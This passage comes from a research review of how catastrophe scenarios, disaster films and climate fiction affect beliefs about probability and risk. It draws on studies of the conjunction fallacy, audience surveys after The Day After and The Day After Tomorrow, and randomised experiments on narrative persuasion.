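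The average estimate was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion plus the suspension. These are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few high estimates. The second figure should have been lower, because an invasion was only one of the ways relations could break down, and two events together can never be more likely than either one alone.

Students made the same mistake with a natural disaster. One group put the chance of a flood drowning more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America at 2.2 per cent. Another group put the chance of such a flood caused by a Californian earthquake at 3.1 per cent, although the first estimate should already have included those floods.

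A believable cause seems to explain much of people's tendency to judge two events together more probable than one of them alone. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, 58 per cent of students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the question paired one man's heart attack with a different man's age, the proportion who made this mistake fell to 29 per cent.

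Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, describes the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's argument that many errors like this fallacy disappear when the question is about frequencies, such as how many out of 100 people fit each description. The forecasters' answers would still be inconsistent, but using frequencies may be a less misleading way to present a scenario.

The Polish result also doesn't show which group's forecast was closer to the truth. The invasion story may have pushed the second group's estimate too high, or it may have reminded them of a real route to a breakdown that the first group had overlooked, leaving the first group's estimate too low. Neither an invasion nor a breakdown happened in 1983, but that doesn't settle the question, because both groups had put the chance below 1 per cent.

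### Five steps, or ten routes

Suppose a novelist describes a pandemic in five steps. A laboratory modifies a virus, a worker catches it, nobody notices, the worker boards a long flight, and officials fail to contain the outbreak. Suppose each step has a 70 per cent chance of happening if the previous steps have happened. Then the chance of the whole story is:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.168

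That is about 17 per cent, or one in six. A reader who considers any single step will think it more likely than not, and may carry that impression over to the whole story.

The reader may also overrate each step. In *Inflation of Conditional Predictions*, by Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork, 30 students saw pairs of words and estimated what percentage of people would answer with the second word on hearing the first. Their average estimate was 49.6 per cent, and the true figure was 9.4 per cent. The researchers think that stating an outcome draws attention to whatever makes it a natural result. Once we read "the worker boards a flight", we think of reasons why a laboratory worker might travel and forget the many weeks when she stays at home. Guessing word associations is very different from judging a disaster, but each step in a story invites the same kind of judgement. If a reader gave each of the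 five steps a 90 per cent chance, those estimates would give the whole story a 59 per cent chance.

Suppose a severe pandemic could start in ten separate ways in the next 20 years, each with a 2 per cent chance. A virus might jump from bats, pigs or poultry, for example, or escape from one of several kinds of laboratory. If no two of these can happen together, the chance that one will happen is 10 × 2 = 20 per cent. If they are independent, so that more than one can happen, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent.

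The danger can be serious even though each of the ten stories has a 98 per cent chance of not happening. Yudkowsky cites evidence that people tend to overestimate the chance that a series of likely events will all happen, and to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely events will. He puts human extinction in the second group because it could come about in many ways, including some that nobody has thought of. A storyteller has to choose one of these ways, because "one of many things might go wrong" makes a poor plot. Readers may therefore overestimate the chance of that particular story and underestimate the overall danger.

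### Is it fair?

Yudkowsky's case against detailed stories begins with the conjunction fallacy. In his essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, he asks readers how many details their favourite futurists add to their predictions. He has also argued that fiction is not evidence about the future. Pandemic novels are a sample of what novelists think will make a good book, whereas past pandemics are a sample, though a small one, of what pandemics are like.

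He also worries about what people will do, and describes an experiment in which business students about to travel to Bangkok for their course said what they would pay for terrorism insurance. On average they offered $17.19 for cover on the flight home alone, $13.90 for both flights and $7.44 for the whole trip, including the flights. A specific picture of danger can thus attract more money than broader protection. Governments may make the same mistake if they prepare for one memorable scenario. Britain's pandemic exercises based on flu did little to prepare it for a coronavirus.

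The best reply to Yudkowsky uses evidence from the same chapter. He reports research from the 1960s on people living on flood plains, who treated the worst flood they remembered as about the worst that could happen. He concludes that people may underestimate the risk of extinction because it has never happened. If someone's estimate is too low for that reason, a vivid story might bring it closer to the truth, and avoiding vivid stories would leave the mistake in place.

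Both arguments are sound, and which one applies depends on whether the audience already overestimates or underestimates the risk. In the COVID-19 survey by Bordalo and colleagues, respondents aged 18 to 30 put their own chance of dying if infected at 8 per cent on average, with a median of 2 per cent. The scientific benchmark was about 0.01 per cent. Those aged 69 and over gave an average of 3.6 per cent and a median of 1 per cent, against a benchmark of about 4.7 per cent. A frightening story about a COVID-19 death would probably have made the older group's estimates more accurate and the younger group's less accurate.

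Two later studies fit this pattern. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* cites one in which imagining a personal scenario raised the perceived risk of passing on the virus only for older adults. In *Thinking of future as an older individual increases perceived risks*, people who were asked to think of themselves as older gave higher risk estimates for diseases of old age but not for COVID-19. The researchers suspect that estimates for COVID-19 were already too high to rise further. Imagining a danger may therefore do less harm than Yudkowsky fears when people already overestimate it, though one null result is weak evidence for that.

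Before they read any warning, people already think some global catastrophes are more likely than others. Americans in the 2018 surveys thought a nuclear attack quite likely, so another frightening story about nuclear war is more likely to push them past a reasonable estimate than a story about a danger they have never heard of. For many of these dangers, experts disagree about the best estimate, so an author can't be sure whether readers' estimates are too high or too low.

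The laboratory also describes a 2021 study in which people judged the risks of the pandemic better after they were given facts about those risks and asked to imagine the consequences. This is the most promising result for anyone who wants to warn with stories, because people learn how large the risk is and also have a reason to care about it.

Tversky and Kahneman made a similar distinction. They thought scenarios could usefully stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is possible, but could badly mislead people who used them as the main way to estimate its probability. President Clinton seems to have used the novel *The Cobra Event* in the first way. Liptak writes in *Pathogen induced collapse* that Clinton took the deputy defence secretary aside and asked whether the novel's attack was plausible.

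### Two written scenarios and their critics

Recent scenarios differ widely in how they treat probability. *Nuclear War: A Scenario* (2024), by the American journalist Annie Jacobsen, is a minute-by-minute account of a war that begins when North Korea fires a missile at Washington without warning. The United States retaliates with missiles that have to fly over Russia, and Russian leaders think they are under attack and fire their own. The book mixes the story with interviews and history, but does not estimate how likely such a war is.

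Critics have objected particularly to the middle of the chain, because an American president could retaliate with weapons that don't fly over Russia. If they are right, the story is much less likely than it seems. But a false alarm or a war over Taiwan could lead to a nuclear exchange by a different route, so the criticism is weak evidence about the overall danger.

Jacobsen's *Biological War: A Scenario* uses the same method. In the scenario, as Liptak describes it, an explosion at Vector, a Russian laboratory, releases a modified plague that destroys much of civilisation within days. The book also covers two real accidents, a 1979 release of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk that killed 68 people and a 2019 explosion at Vector that released nothing. These cases show that laboratory accidents happen, but also that the worst outcome is far from the usual one, which a reader absorbed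 in the story could easily miss.

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes month by month how companies might build artificial intelligence that surpasses people. In one of its two endings, the AI kills almost everyone. Its authors were more open about the odds than Jacobsen. They explained that the story showed roughly what they thought was most likely to happen, and that their median forecast for such AI was somewhat later than 2027.

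The difference between the most likely year and the median year is easy to miss. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20 per cent chance of happening in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, 10 per cent in 2029, 8 per cent in 2030, and 47 per cent later or never. Then 2027 is the most likely year, even though the forecaster thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the event won't happen then, and the median is 2030. Many people will remember only the year in the title.

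The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that the story needs so many unlikely steps that its probability must be tiny. He is right about the story as written, and its authors never claimed that every detail would come true. But a low probability for this plot doesn't make a catastrophe from AI equally unlikely, and the same is true of Jacobsen's missile scenario and nuclear war. The two endings partly offset the effect of imagining a catastrophe, since they remind readers that events could go another way. They may not be enough, because Koriat and colleagues found that people's estimates remained too high even when the researchers prompted them to consider other outcomes.

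### What a fair scenario would disclose

A fair author would give one probability for the story and another for the danger it illustrates. Readers may take the story for a forecast if it has no probability attached, and if the danger has none of its own, they may dismiss it as soon as a critic finds a weak step in the story. Both figures need a time period and a source, and if experts disagree by a factor of ten, the author should give the range.

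The author should also explain why they chose this story. The most likely, most instructive and most frightening scenarios are usually different, and readers can judge a story better if they know which kind it is. A list of what is real and what is invented would also help. For example, readers of *Biological War* would benefit from knowing that the real explosion at Vector released nothing.

Accurate numbers can also mislead. In *The Unlikelihood Effect*, Karmarkar and Kupor told 390 people that everyone had a 58 per cent chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. Some also read the names of seven kinds of flea that spread it, and others read the names along with the chance of infection from each, about 8 per cent. People who saw the separate chances thought infection less likely, although everyone had read the same total. The researchers suggest that people partly average the small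 numbers instead of adding them.

Listing ten routes to a pandemic at 2 per cent each could therefore make a 20 per cent danger seem smaller, even with the total printed above the list. Leaving out the separate figures could make the danger seem larger, because earlier studies that Karmarkar and Kupor cite found that listing causes without numbers makes an outcome seem more likely.

Gigerenzer's argument is a reason to give the figures as frequencies. A note at the front of the invented pandemic novel might read: "Of 100 possible versions of the next 20 years, we think about 20 include a pandemic this bad. In about two of those 20, it starts roughly as it does here." Before publication, the author could show the novel and the note to a few hundred people and ask them how likely a pandemic this bad is in the next 20 years. If most answers are far from 20 per cent, such as 5 or 60, the note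 needs rewriting.

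## Did famous disaster films change what their audiences believed?

Researchers have surveyed audiences of famous disaster films, often both before and after they watched. People thought about nuclear war more after *The Day After* (1983) and worried more about climate change after *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004). There is little sign that either film made people think the catastrophe it showed was more likely, and in two studies of the 2004 film viewers thought it less likely.

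### A hundred million viewers

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas City and the farms and towns around it. About 100 million people watched, more than half the country's adults, according to *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012). The main characters are a surgeon, a farming family preparing for a daughter's wedding, and airmen from a nearby missile base. By the end most of them are dead or dying. No character expresses a view on nuclear weapons policy. The Defense Department offered to help with the production if the script blamed the Soviet Union for the war, but the film-makers refused.

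The film had been in the news for weeks before it aired. Campaigners for a nuclear freeze, under which both superpowers would stop building new weapons, passed around advance copies and organised viewing parties. Conservatives called it propaganda. Psychiatrists advised people not to watch alone, and doctors in the campaign group Physicians for Social Responsibility kept the next day free for distressed viewers. The group's members appeared on more than 150 television programmes and more than 100 radio programmes around the time of the broadcast. Hotlines for upset viewers received few calls.

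### Viewers and non-viewers

The psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed dozens of studies of the film in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986). She concludes that its main effect was to get people thinking about nuclear war, and that this faded after several weeks. People also expected a nuclear war to bring less food, worse medical care, more social chaos and fewer survivors than they had expected before. Some felt more worried for at least a couple of weeks.

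The best of these studies were panel surveys, which question the same people twice. Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak interviewed people two weeks before the broadcast of *The Day After* and again afterwards. They report that many of the changes appeared in the whole sample, including people who had not watched (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989, *Fallout From The Day After*). In another panel, Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman found that people thought more about nuclear war if they had read newspaper articles about the film or discussed it with others, and that the film had more effect on less-educated viewers.

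Non-viewers' answers change how we should read all the research on these films. Suppose people rate how often they think about nuclear war on a seven-point scale, and the average rises from 3.0 to 4.0 among viewers and from 2.8 to 3.6 among non-viewers. If we surveyed only viewers, we would attribute the full one-point rise to the film. Subtracting the rise among non-viewers leaves only 0.2 points that we can attribute to watching it. The other 0.8 might come from the headlines and conversations that the film set off, from unrelated news, or from the first interview, which could have prompted people to think about nuclear war.

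There was also plenty of news unrelated to the film. On 30 October, in a Sunday magazine with 80 million readers, the astronomer Carl Sagan introduced the public to "nuclear winter", the theory that smoke and dust from a nuclear war would block out the sun. The panel surveys are therefore good evidence that the events of autumn 1983 made Americans think about nuclear war, but weaker evidence that the film did.

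### What stayed the same

Multiple studies found no change in what people wanted the government to do about nuclear weapons, including their support for arms control and their views on defence spending. Fiske found the same pattern with an earlier film, *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*, which made viewers more anxious without changing their views on policy.

One reason is that the film had little left to persuade people of. About 77 per cent of Americans already supported a mutual nuclear freeze, and about 70 per cent already rated their chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor. The film also didn't suggest a policy, so viewers could take it as support for whichever one they already favoured. Secretary of State George Shultz appeared on ABC straight afterwards and argued that the film showed why America needed its nuclear deterrent.

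This may help explain an odd result. In *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) describe random national telephone surveys carried out before and after the film on the evening of the broadcast. Opinions on weapons and nuclear war changed little, but support for President Reagan rose. The researchers call this a rally-round-the-flag effect, the tendency to back a leader when the country seems in danger. The campaigners who handed out viewing guides had hoped for nearly the opposite.

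The evidence is more mixed on how likely people thought a nuclear war was. Fiske's review found essentially no effect. Overpeck cites a poll reported in *Time* in which people thought nuclear war less likely after watching. Schofield and Pavelchak found that estimates of the probability did change.

Polls that put the same question to fresh samples are a useful check because none of the respondents has answered it before. Powell (2023) collects such polls in a master's thesis, *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*. In June 1983, 51 per cent of Americans said they worried "a lot" about the possibility of nuclear war. The figure was 59 per cent in late September, three weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and 60 per cent in early December, after the film. Powell also averaged the polls on whether nuclear war was likely or inevitable. About 40 per cent of people thought so in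 1982 and slightly fewer in 1983, with no visible jump after November. The questions differed from poll to poll, which could hide a small change, but a large one would probably show.

A real attack that killed everyone on board an airliner therefore seems to have moved the worry figure by eight points, while the most-watched television film in history moved it by about one. The comparison is rough, because polls like these can easily be off by three points either way and other things happened that autumn.

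The effect of *The Day After* on action was mostly limited to intentions. Schofield and Pavelchak found that people, especially viewers, were more likely to say they would do something against nuclear war, but felt less able to make a difference. People did call antinuclear groups, but mainly for information. Fiske found no flood of letters or calls to Congress or the White House, although Overpeck reports that the White House switchboard needed a day to count the calls it received. Fiske thinks people act when a danger is on their minds and they believe they can do something about it, and that the film only put the danger on their minds.

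### The president's diary

President Ronald Reagan watched a tape of the film at Camp David on 10 October 1983, almost six weeks before the public saw it. In his *Diary Entry* for that day, he called it "very effective" and wrote that it "left me greatly depressed". He signed an arms-reduction treaty with the Soviet Union in December 1987, and people often credit the film with changing his mind.

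Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, makes a careful version of the claim, arguing that the events of that autumn, including the film, led to "a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy". The other events included the destruction of the Korean airliner and a NATO exercise in November that the Soviet military nearly mistook for a real attack. They all happened within about ten weeks, so nobody can isolate the film's effect. Craig also thinks Reagan already wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, in which case the film strengthened an existing conviction.

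Reagan's diary is excellent evidence of what he felt, but not of a change in policy. According to Overpeck, Reagan concluded that America must do all it could "to have a deterrent", so that there would never be a nuclear war. That was already his policy, and Gizmodo interprets the diary as showing that he thought the film supported it. He continued to insist that new American missiles go to Europe. The only decision Overpeck connects with the film is an order to speed up research on the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned missile shield Reagan had announced the previous March. The superpowers did not return to arms talks for more than a year.

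Historians disagree about whether Reagan reversed course at all. The Hoover Institution's *Reagan's Plan* favours the view that he was a shrewd strategist who had wanted to win the Cold War all along. A historian interviewed for The Open University's *The Day After 40 years on* sees a more conciliatory Reagan from autumn 1983, especially once Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985. But he thinks it an exaggeration to say that the film changed the course of the Cold War, and calls it one factor among many, which seems right. The case that the film influenced Reagan is weaker than the case that *The Cobra Event* influenced Clinton, because a scholar has at least connected that novel to a particular meeting.

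### An ice age at the cinema

In *The Day After Tomorrow*, global warming shuts down the Atlantic circulation, a giant wave floods Manhattan, and an ice age arrives within days. The film opened in more than 80 countries in May 2004. Some climate scientists feared that such an exaggerated story would make the public dismiss climate change, while campaigners hoped it would make people take it seriously.

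In June 2004, Thomas Lowe and colleagues at the University of East Anglia gave filmgoers at a Norwich cinema a questionnaire before they saw *The Day After Tomorrow* and a nearly identical one straight after. *Does tomorrow ever come?* (Lowe, Brown and colleagues, 2006) reports the results for 301 people. Their average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale, an effect size (Cohen's d) of about 0.2. Concern did not change for 61 per cent of them, rose for 26 per cent and fell for 12 per cent.

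People left the cinema more worried about climate change but thought they were slightly less likely to experience it in their own lifetime. Their average rating of that likelihood fell from 5.55 before the film to 5.32 after it, on a scale from 1 (absolutely impossible) to 8 (absolutely certain). The fall is small (a d of a little over 0.1) but statistically significant.

Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz (2004), of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, found the same combination in a larger sample. For *Double Impact*, they questioned 1,118 people at cinemas in six German cities before and after the film. Afterwards, people thought climate change was less likely but were more willing to act or ask politicians to act. The film also seems to have improved their opinion of scientists.

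Two other studies from 2004 partly fit this pattern. Andrew Balmford and colleagues in Cambridge found that British filmgoers were more concerned after seeing the film but understood the science less well. Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed Americans nationally a few weeks after the release and found that those who had seen the film were more worried about global warming than those who had not. His results look the most favourable to the film, but he compared different people, and the viewers may already have been more worried before they saw it.

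The fall in perceived likelihood conflicts with the experiments on imagination, which suggest that it should rise, because few people can have pictured the collapse of an ocean current as clearly as this film's audience. One possible explanation is that people grouped the danger with the fictional threats in other films. In focus groups that Lowe and colleagues held a month later, one participant compared the film with *28 Days Later*, and said they had spent about a month after seeing that film wondering how to protect their family from zombies. Others said that they could not tell which parts were science and which were Hollywood. Some thought they would have taken the same story more seriously from the BBC.

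The question may also have meant something different to people after the film. Before it, most people took "climate change" to mean slow warming. Reusswig and colleagues point out that the film replaced this idea with something abrupt, close and cold. Someone who pictured frozen skyscrapers while answering the second questionnaire could sensibly rate climate change as less likely without having changed their view of warming. If so, part of the fall in judged likelihood reflects a change in how people understood the term.

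The film was still a poor science lesson. After seeing it, the Norwich audience rated the likelihood of sudden climate change as the film showed it at 4.34 out of 8, close to the middle of the scale. The Potsdam team classed the film's ice age as very improbable or false, and its sudden plunges in temperature as false. People may have left the cinema taking the fictional danger too seriously and the real one not seriously enough. Nobody asked them about the fictional danger beforehand, so we can't be sure that the film was responsible.

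In Norwich, people also became more concerned about radioactive waste and the loss of wildlife, which the film is not about. Their concern about terrorism, AIDS, poverty and genetically modified food did not change significantly. This looks more like general unease about what people are doing to the planet than something they learned about the climate.

Immediately after the film, 44 per cent said that they would try to do more about climate change, and fewer than 5 per cent saw no point in doing anything. A month later the urge had faded. "The feelings fade", as one focus group member put it. Some members were recycling more, though recycling has little effect on ocean currents, and several complained that the film had not told them what to do. The focus groups had only 11 people, but their account matches what happened after *The Day After*, when people stopped thinking about nuclear war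 within weeks.

### Who chooses to watch

Because people choose what they watch, viewers and non-viewers can hold very different beliefs even if a film has no effect. Suppose that 40 in every 100 adults are very worried about climate change, and that a film about it changes nobody's mind. A quarter of the worried adults watch it, but only a tenth of the other 60 do. The audience is then 10 worried people and 6 others, so 63 per cent of viewers are very worried. Among the 84 non-viewers, 30 are very worried, so the figure is 36 per cent, 27 percentage points lower.

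The size of this problem depends on the film. In Norwich, 74 per cent of the audience had come because they liked the trailer, and only 5 per cent because they were interested in films about the climate or the environment. A blockbuster advertised with scenes of tidal waves may draw a fairly ordinary audience.

*Don't Look Up*, which Netflix released in December 2021, probably didn't change what its audience believed. In Adam McKay's satire, politicians and television presenters refuse to take an approaching comet seriously, and he meant the comet to represent climate change. Polling suggested that Americans divided over the film along party lines, as we'd expect if people's politics determined whether they watched it and how they reacted. This makes any difference between viewers and non-viewers very hard to interpret. Melissa Merry and Rodger Payne studied the film with a national survey,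 which can reach people whom a survey in a cinema foyer would miss, but can't remove the differences between those who chose to watch and those who didn't.

People can also watch the same film and draw opposite lessons from it. In 1983 a television news programme followed two families who had campaigned on opposite sides of the nuclear debate. The family that supported deterrence thought *The Day After* was propaganda meant to stop Americans from defending themselves, while the family that supported a freeze thought it was a slap in the face for the complacent. Neither could point to a particular scene that supported or contradicted their position. If a film moves two groups in opposite directions and the shifts cancel out, a survey that reports only averages would show no effect.

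### Questionnaires in the foyer

Cinema audiences don't represent the public, even when they have no special interest in the subject. In Norwich, 46 per cent of the sample were under 30 and only 1 per cent were 60 or older. About a quarter of the 404 filmgoers recruited there never handed in a usable second questionnaire. If the film had bored the people who left without filling it in, the results overstate its effect. In Germany, Reusswig and colleagues followed up fewer than one in seven of their sample by telephone a month later.

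Most of the measurements came too soon after viewing to show whether any change in belief lasted. Some people filled in a form in the cinema foyer, and others answered a telephone survey on the night of a broadcast. Warnings about catastrophes need to work for years, but the longest follow-up in any of these studies of *The Day After Tomorrow* was about a month.

Answering the first questionnaire can also change how people answer the second. People who have just rated their concern about climate change will watch the film with that question in mind, and may guess afterwards that the researchers hope to see a change. To limit this, Lowe and colleagues listed climate change among other world problems, and the interviewers did not mention that they came from a climate research centre. A more reliable solution is to give the first questionnaire to a randomly chosen half of the audience and the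 second to everyone. If the two halves answer the second similarly, the first probably did not distort the results.

Most of these faults, including keen viewers, early measurement and a wish to please the researcher, tend to make a film look more influential than it is. The rise in concern in Norwich is therefore less secure than its statistical significance suggests. The failure to find any change in policy views after *The Day After* is more convincing, because so many studies looked for a change in conditions that should have made one easier to find.

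*A House of Dynamite* (2025), directed by Kathryn Bigelow, would be a good film for a better study. It follows American officials in the minutes after an unidentified enemy launches a missile at Chicago, and it ends before the missile lands, so unlike *The Day After* it never shows the victims. Researchers could survey a random national sample a month or two after people had seen the film, and ask separately how worried they are, how likely they think a nuclear attack is, and whether they have given money or written to anyone. They would still be comparing people who chose to watch the film with people who chose something else, and only a randomised experiment can avoid this problem.

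## What do randomised experiments with stories show?

Since about 2009, researchers have run dozens of randomised experiments with stories. Random assignment avoids the problem that audiences choose what they watch. On average, the stories slightly changed attitudes and beliefs. Far fewer experiments measured whether people then gave up money or time, and their results conflict.

### How a story might persuade

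People who feel that someone is trying to change their minds often resist by thinking of counterarguments. A smoker who reads a leaflet about lung cancer may remember an uncle who smoked until he was 90. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) describes two ways a story might avoid this resistance. Readers absorbed in a plot may not notice the attempt to persuade them, and stopping to argue would spoil their enjoyment. Readers who identify with a character, seeing events from that person's point of view, tend to trust the character and accept things they would otherwise dispute. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) adds that characters who do well can serve as models to copy.

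The measured effects of these processes are small. Ratcliff and Sun, in *Overcoming resistance through narratives*, pooled nine experiments that compared stories with other kinds of message. People argued less against the stories, but the correlation was −0.13, so the kind of message explained under 2 per cent of the variation.

Absorption seems to explain even less. In Oschatz and Marker's analysis, stories absorbed people more than other messages did (a standardised effect of 0.21), but greater absorption went with only slightly more persuasion (0.05). Multiplying the two gives the part of stories' persuasive advantage that comes through absorption, about 0.01, while the rest of the advantage was 0.13. These figures are rough because only seven of the 14 experiments measured absorption or something similar.

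Absorption is also hard to study because researchers cannot randomly assign it. Merry and Payne surveyed 2,045 people for *Narrative Transportation and the Persuasive Power of the Film Don't Look Up* and examined whether immersion in the film predicted their attitudes to climate change. But people who already worry about the climate may find a satire about ignored scientists more absorbing.

*Strategic Storytelling* reports three experiments in which putting facts inside a story sometimes made them more persuasive and sometimes less. Readers who aren't looking for the weak points in a warning may also miss its strong points, so getting them to argue less doesn't always help. An astronomer with good data on an asteroid might therefore do better to present the data without a story.

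### Stories compared with silence and with facts

Rahmani and colleagues pooled 77 comparisons from experiments with films, television, radio dramas and other recorded stories, involving 24,380 people. Most tested a story against no message or an unrelated message. In those tests, stories moved beliefs by 0.32 standard deviations in the intended direction, intentions by 0.30, attitudes by 0.28 and behaviour by 0.21.

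Earlier estimates for beliefs and attitudes were similar. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) found correlations of 0.17 for beliefs and 0.19 for attitudes, equivalent to a d of just under 0.4. For behaviour it found a correlation of 0.23, or a d of nearly 0.5, based on only five studies with 978 people. The newer estimate for behaviour is less than half as large.

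Even the newer averages probably overstate the effect a story would have in public life. The average effect was 0.32 in laboratories and 0.28 online, but 0.11 in field experiments, where people came across the stories in roughly their normal surroundings. The field estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

Someone planning a warning usually has to choose between a story and plain information, and stories have a smaller advantage in that comparison. Across 14 such comparisons, Rahmani and colleagues found that stories did better by 0.23 on average (margin of error −0.13 to 0.60). Oschatz and Marker put the advantage at 0.14 (0.05 to 0.24). *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, a meta-analysis of 25 studies, found about the same advantage for health messages, but no significant effect for printed stories.

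The advantage of stories depends on which outcome is measured. Oschatz and Marker found that stories did better than other messages on attitudes (0.17) and intentions (0.16), but not on beliefs (0.02). In *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2015), another meta-analysis of health messages, statistics had more influence than stories on beliefs and attitudes, and stories had more influence only on intentions. On environmental subjects, Choi, Chen and Guo (2025), in *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, found that stories raised risk perception as well as intentions. Campaigners therefore have some reason to tell a story when they want people to plan to do something, but they can't assume that a story will work better than a number when they want people to revise a probability.

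The effects of stories seem to fade. Rahmani and colleagues found an average effect of 0.27 straight after the story and 0.20 when researchers waited at least a week. These averages come mostly from different studies, but in almost every study that questioned the same people more than once, the effect shrank. Oschatz and Marker found that the advantage of stories over other messages was just as large up to six months later (0.16), but this advantage can stay the same while both effects fade. For example, if a story first shifts attitudes by 0.40 and a leaflet by 0.26, and the shifts later fall to 0.20 and 0.06, the gap is 0.14 both times.

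Rahmani and colleagues suspect that the main advantage of stories is that people want to watch them. That would be a big advantage for a warning, but it may not hold for fiction that advertises its subject. For *Does Climate Fiction Make a Difference?*, Schneider-Mayerson surveyed 161 readers of climate novels and found that they tended to be younger, more liberal and more worried about climate change than people who don't read such books.

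### Two short stories and a television episode

Climate fiction is the closest that most of this research comes to a warning about a future catastrophe. *Environmental Literature as Persuasion* (Schneider-Mayerson, Gustafson and colleagues, 2020) reports the first experiment on reading it, which tested two short stories on 1,671 Americans from the "concerned" and "cautious" groups in a Yale classification of opinion on climate change. Some read Paolo Bacigalupi's "The Tamarisk Hunter", which is set in a drought-stricken future. Others read Helen Simpson's "In-Flight Entertainment", which is set in the present and is about people denying or accepting the seriousness of climate change. A control group read a story by David Foster Wallace.

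Both climate stories made readers slightly more worried, more convinced that warming would harm them and future generations, and more likely to expect droughts, poverty and refugees. Empirical Ecocriticism's *Article on the First Experimental Test* reports that absorption in the story and identification with the characters partly explained many of these effects. The two stories worked about equally well, so showing a ruined future doesn't seem to have been necessary.

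When the researchers questioned the same people again a month later, the effects were no longer statistically significant. Schneider-Mayerson thinks the experiment shows the minimum effect fiction can have, because people usually read whole novels and encounter the same message many times. That may be right, but his experiment didn't test it, since each person read only one short story.

*Climate Fiction, Real Impact* describes a trial that tracked the decline more closely. It had 1,014 participants and used an episode about climate change from the American political drama *Madam Secretary*. The researchers measured beliefs and attitudes before the episode, straight after it, and again three to five and seven to ten days later. Support for the climate message rose and then tended to decline, but much of the change remained at the last measurement. Both trials are consistent with the effect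 of a single story lasting for days and disappearing within weeks, much as thoughts of nuclear war faded after *The Day After*.

### George's lunch

Experiments that compare climate stories with climate facts have given mixed results. *Cli-fi videos can increase charitable donations* (2024) describes two American examples. Morris and colleagues found in a study of 158 people that a story about a woman who reduces her waste led to more recycling and larger donations than plain information did. Wong-Parodi and Feygina's study of 438 people used stories about Arctic warming, including one about harm to Santa Claus and his reindeer. These stories did no better than facts about the Arctic, and seemed to weaken people's intentions to help limit climate change.

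The British trial reported in the same paper was larger and preregistered. In March 2022 the researchers randomly divided 1,085 adults into five groups. One group read a text about changes to diet and energy use, adapted from a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. Another read a story of similar length about George, who eats a vegan lunch and signs a petition for his organisation to aim for net-zero emissions. A third group listened to George's story, a fourth watched it as an animation, and a control group read about a day in George's life unrelated to the environment.

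Among people who read a text, those given the facts supported climate policies most, at 4.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.45 for both the story and control groups (d = 0.21). They were also more willing to cut their own impact, for instance by hosting a picnic without meat. The facts made people much sadder and guiltier than the story did, but this didn't discourage them.

The researchers also let each participant give any share of £1 they had earned to an environmental charity. They then picked five participants at random and paid out only those people's choices, multiplied by 20. Those who watched the animation gave 47p on average and the control group gave 39p (d = 0.24). Neither the facts nor the printed story raised donations. The overall test across the versions of the story was not significant (p = 0.09), so the result for the animation could be due to chance. The gifts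 were also cheap, since giving away the whole £1 cost a participant about 9p on average.

No group, including the one that read the IPCC text, reported being more absorbed than the others. If the animation worked, reported absorption does not explain why.

The result for the printed story also casts some doubt on an earlier finding. In 2022 Sabherwal and Shreedhar tested a similar text on 903 British adults. *Stories of intentional action mobilise climate policy support and action intentions* reports that a story about a character who set out to protect the environment raised readers' support for climate policy and their intentions to act. Stories whose characters did the same things for their health or for status had less effect. George's story is an adaptation of the 2022 story, but its readers supported climate policy no more than the control group did. The 2022 story did not raise donations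 either.

### Annie's march

The strongest result comes from Page, Ruebeck and Walsh (2023), in *The narrative of policy change*. They recruited about 6,000 Americans who believed that people cause climate change but did not know that the government had made substantial progress on it in 2022. Congress had passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in American history, that August. A third of the participants watched a video about climate targets that left out the law, a third watched a version that explained the law, and the rest watched the explanation and then a five-minute animated film that the researchers had written and that cost about $11,000 to make.

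In the film, a young woman called Annie loses her dog, Gilbert, to heatstroke. She is angry and hopeless until an old man persuades her to help with a climate march. Thousands of people turn up to march for Gilbert, Annie's interview airs nationwide, and the government eventually passes a climate bill.

| Outcome | Effect of explaining the law | Further effect of the film |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that government responds to citizens | +0.07 standard deviations | +0.51 standard deviations |
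| Gift to climate campaigners out of a possible $80 | None | +$2.88 (19 per cent) |
| Clicking on a map of climate marches | None | From about 8 to 12 per cent of people |
| Steps towards emailing Congress | None | None |

Between one and four days later, participants received what looked like an unrelated survey from a different researcher. Nobody said they had connected the two. Those who had seen the film still believed more strongly that citizens can influence government (by 0.20 standard deviations, on somewhat different questions), and still gave 16 per cent more to climate lobbying, so they were not just trying to please the people who had shown them the film. The follow-up was too early to show whether the effect would have lasted a month.

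The donations are less impressive than they look, because only one participant would receive the $80. Promising to give it all away cost each person little more than a cent on average. Emailing Congress took some effort, and the film had no detectable effect on it. About 15 per cent of the people who hadn't learned about the law clicked through to the page for sending an email, and the researchers could rule out the film changing that share by more than 2.3 percentage points.

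### Was it the happy ending?

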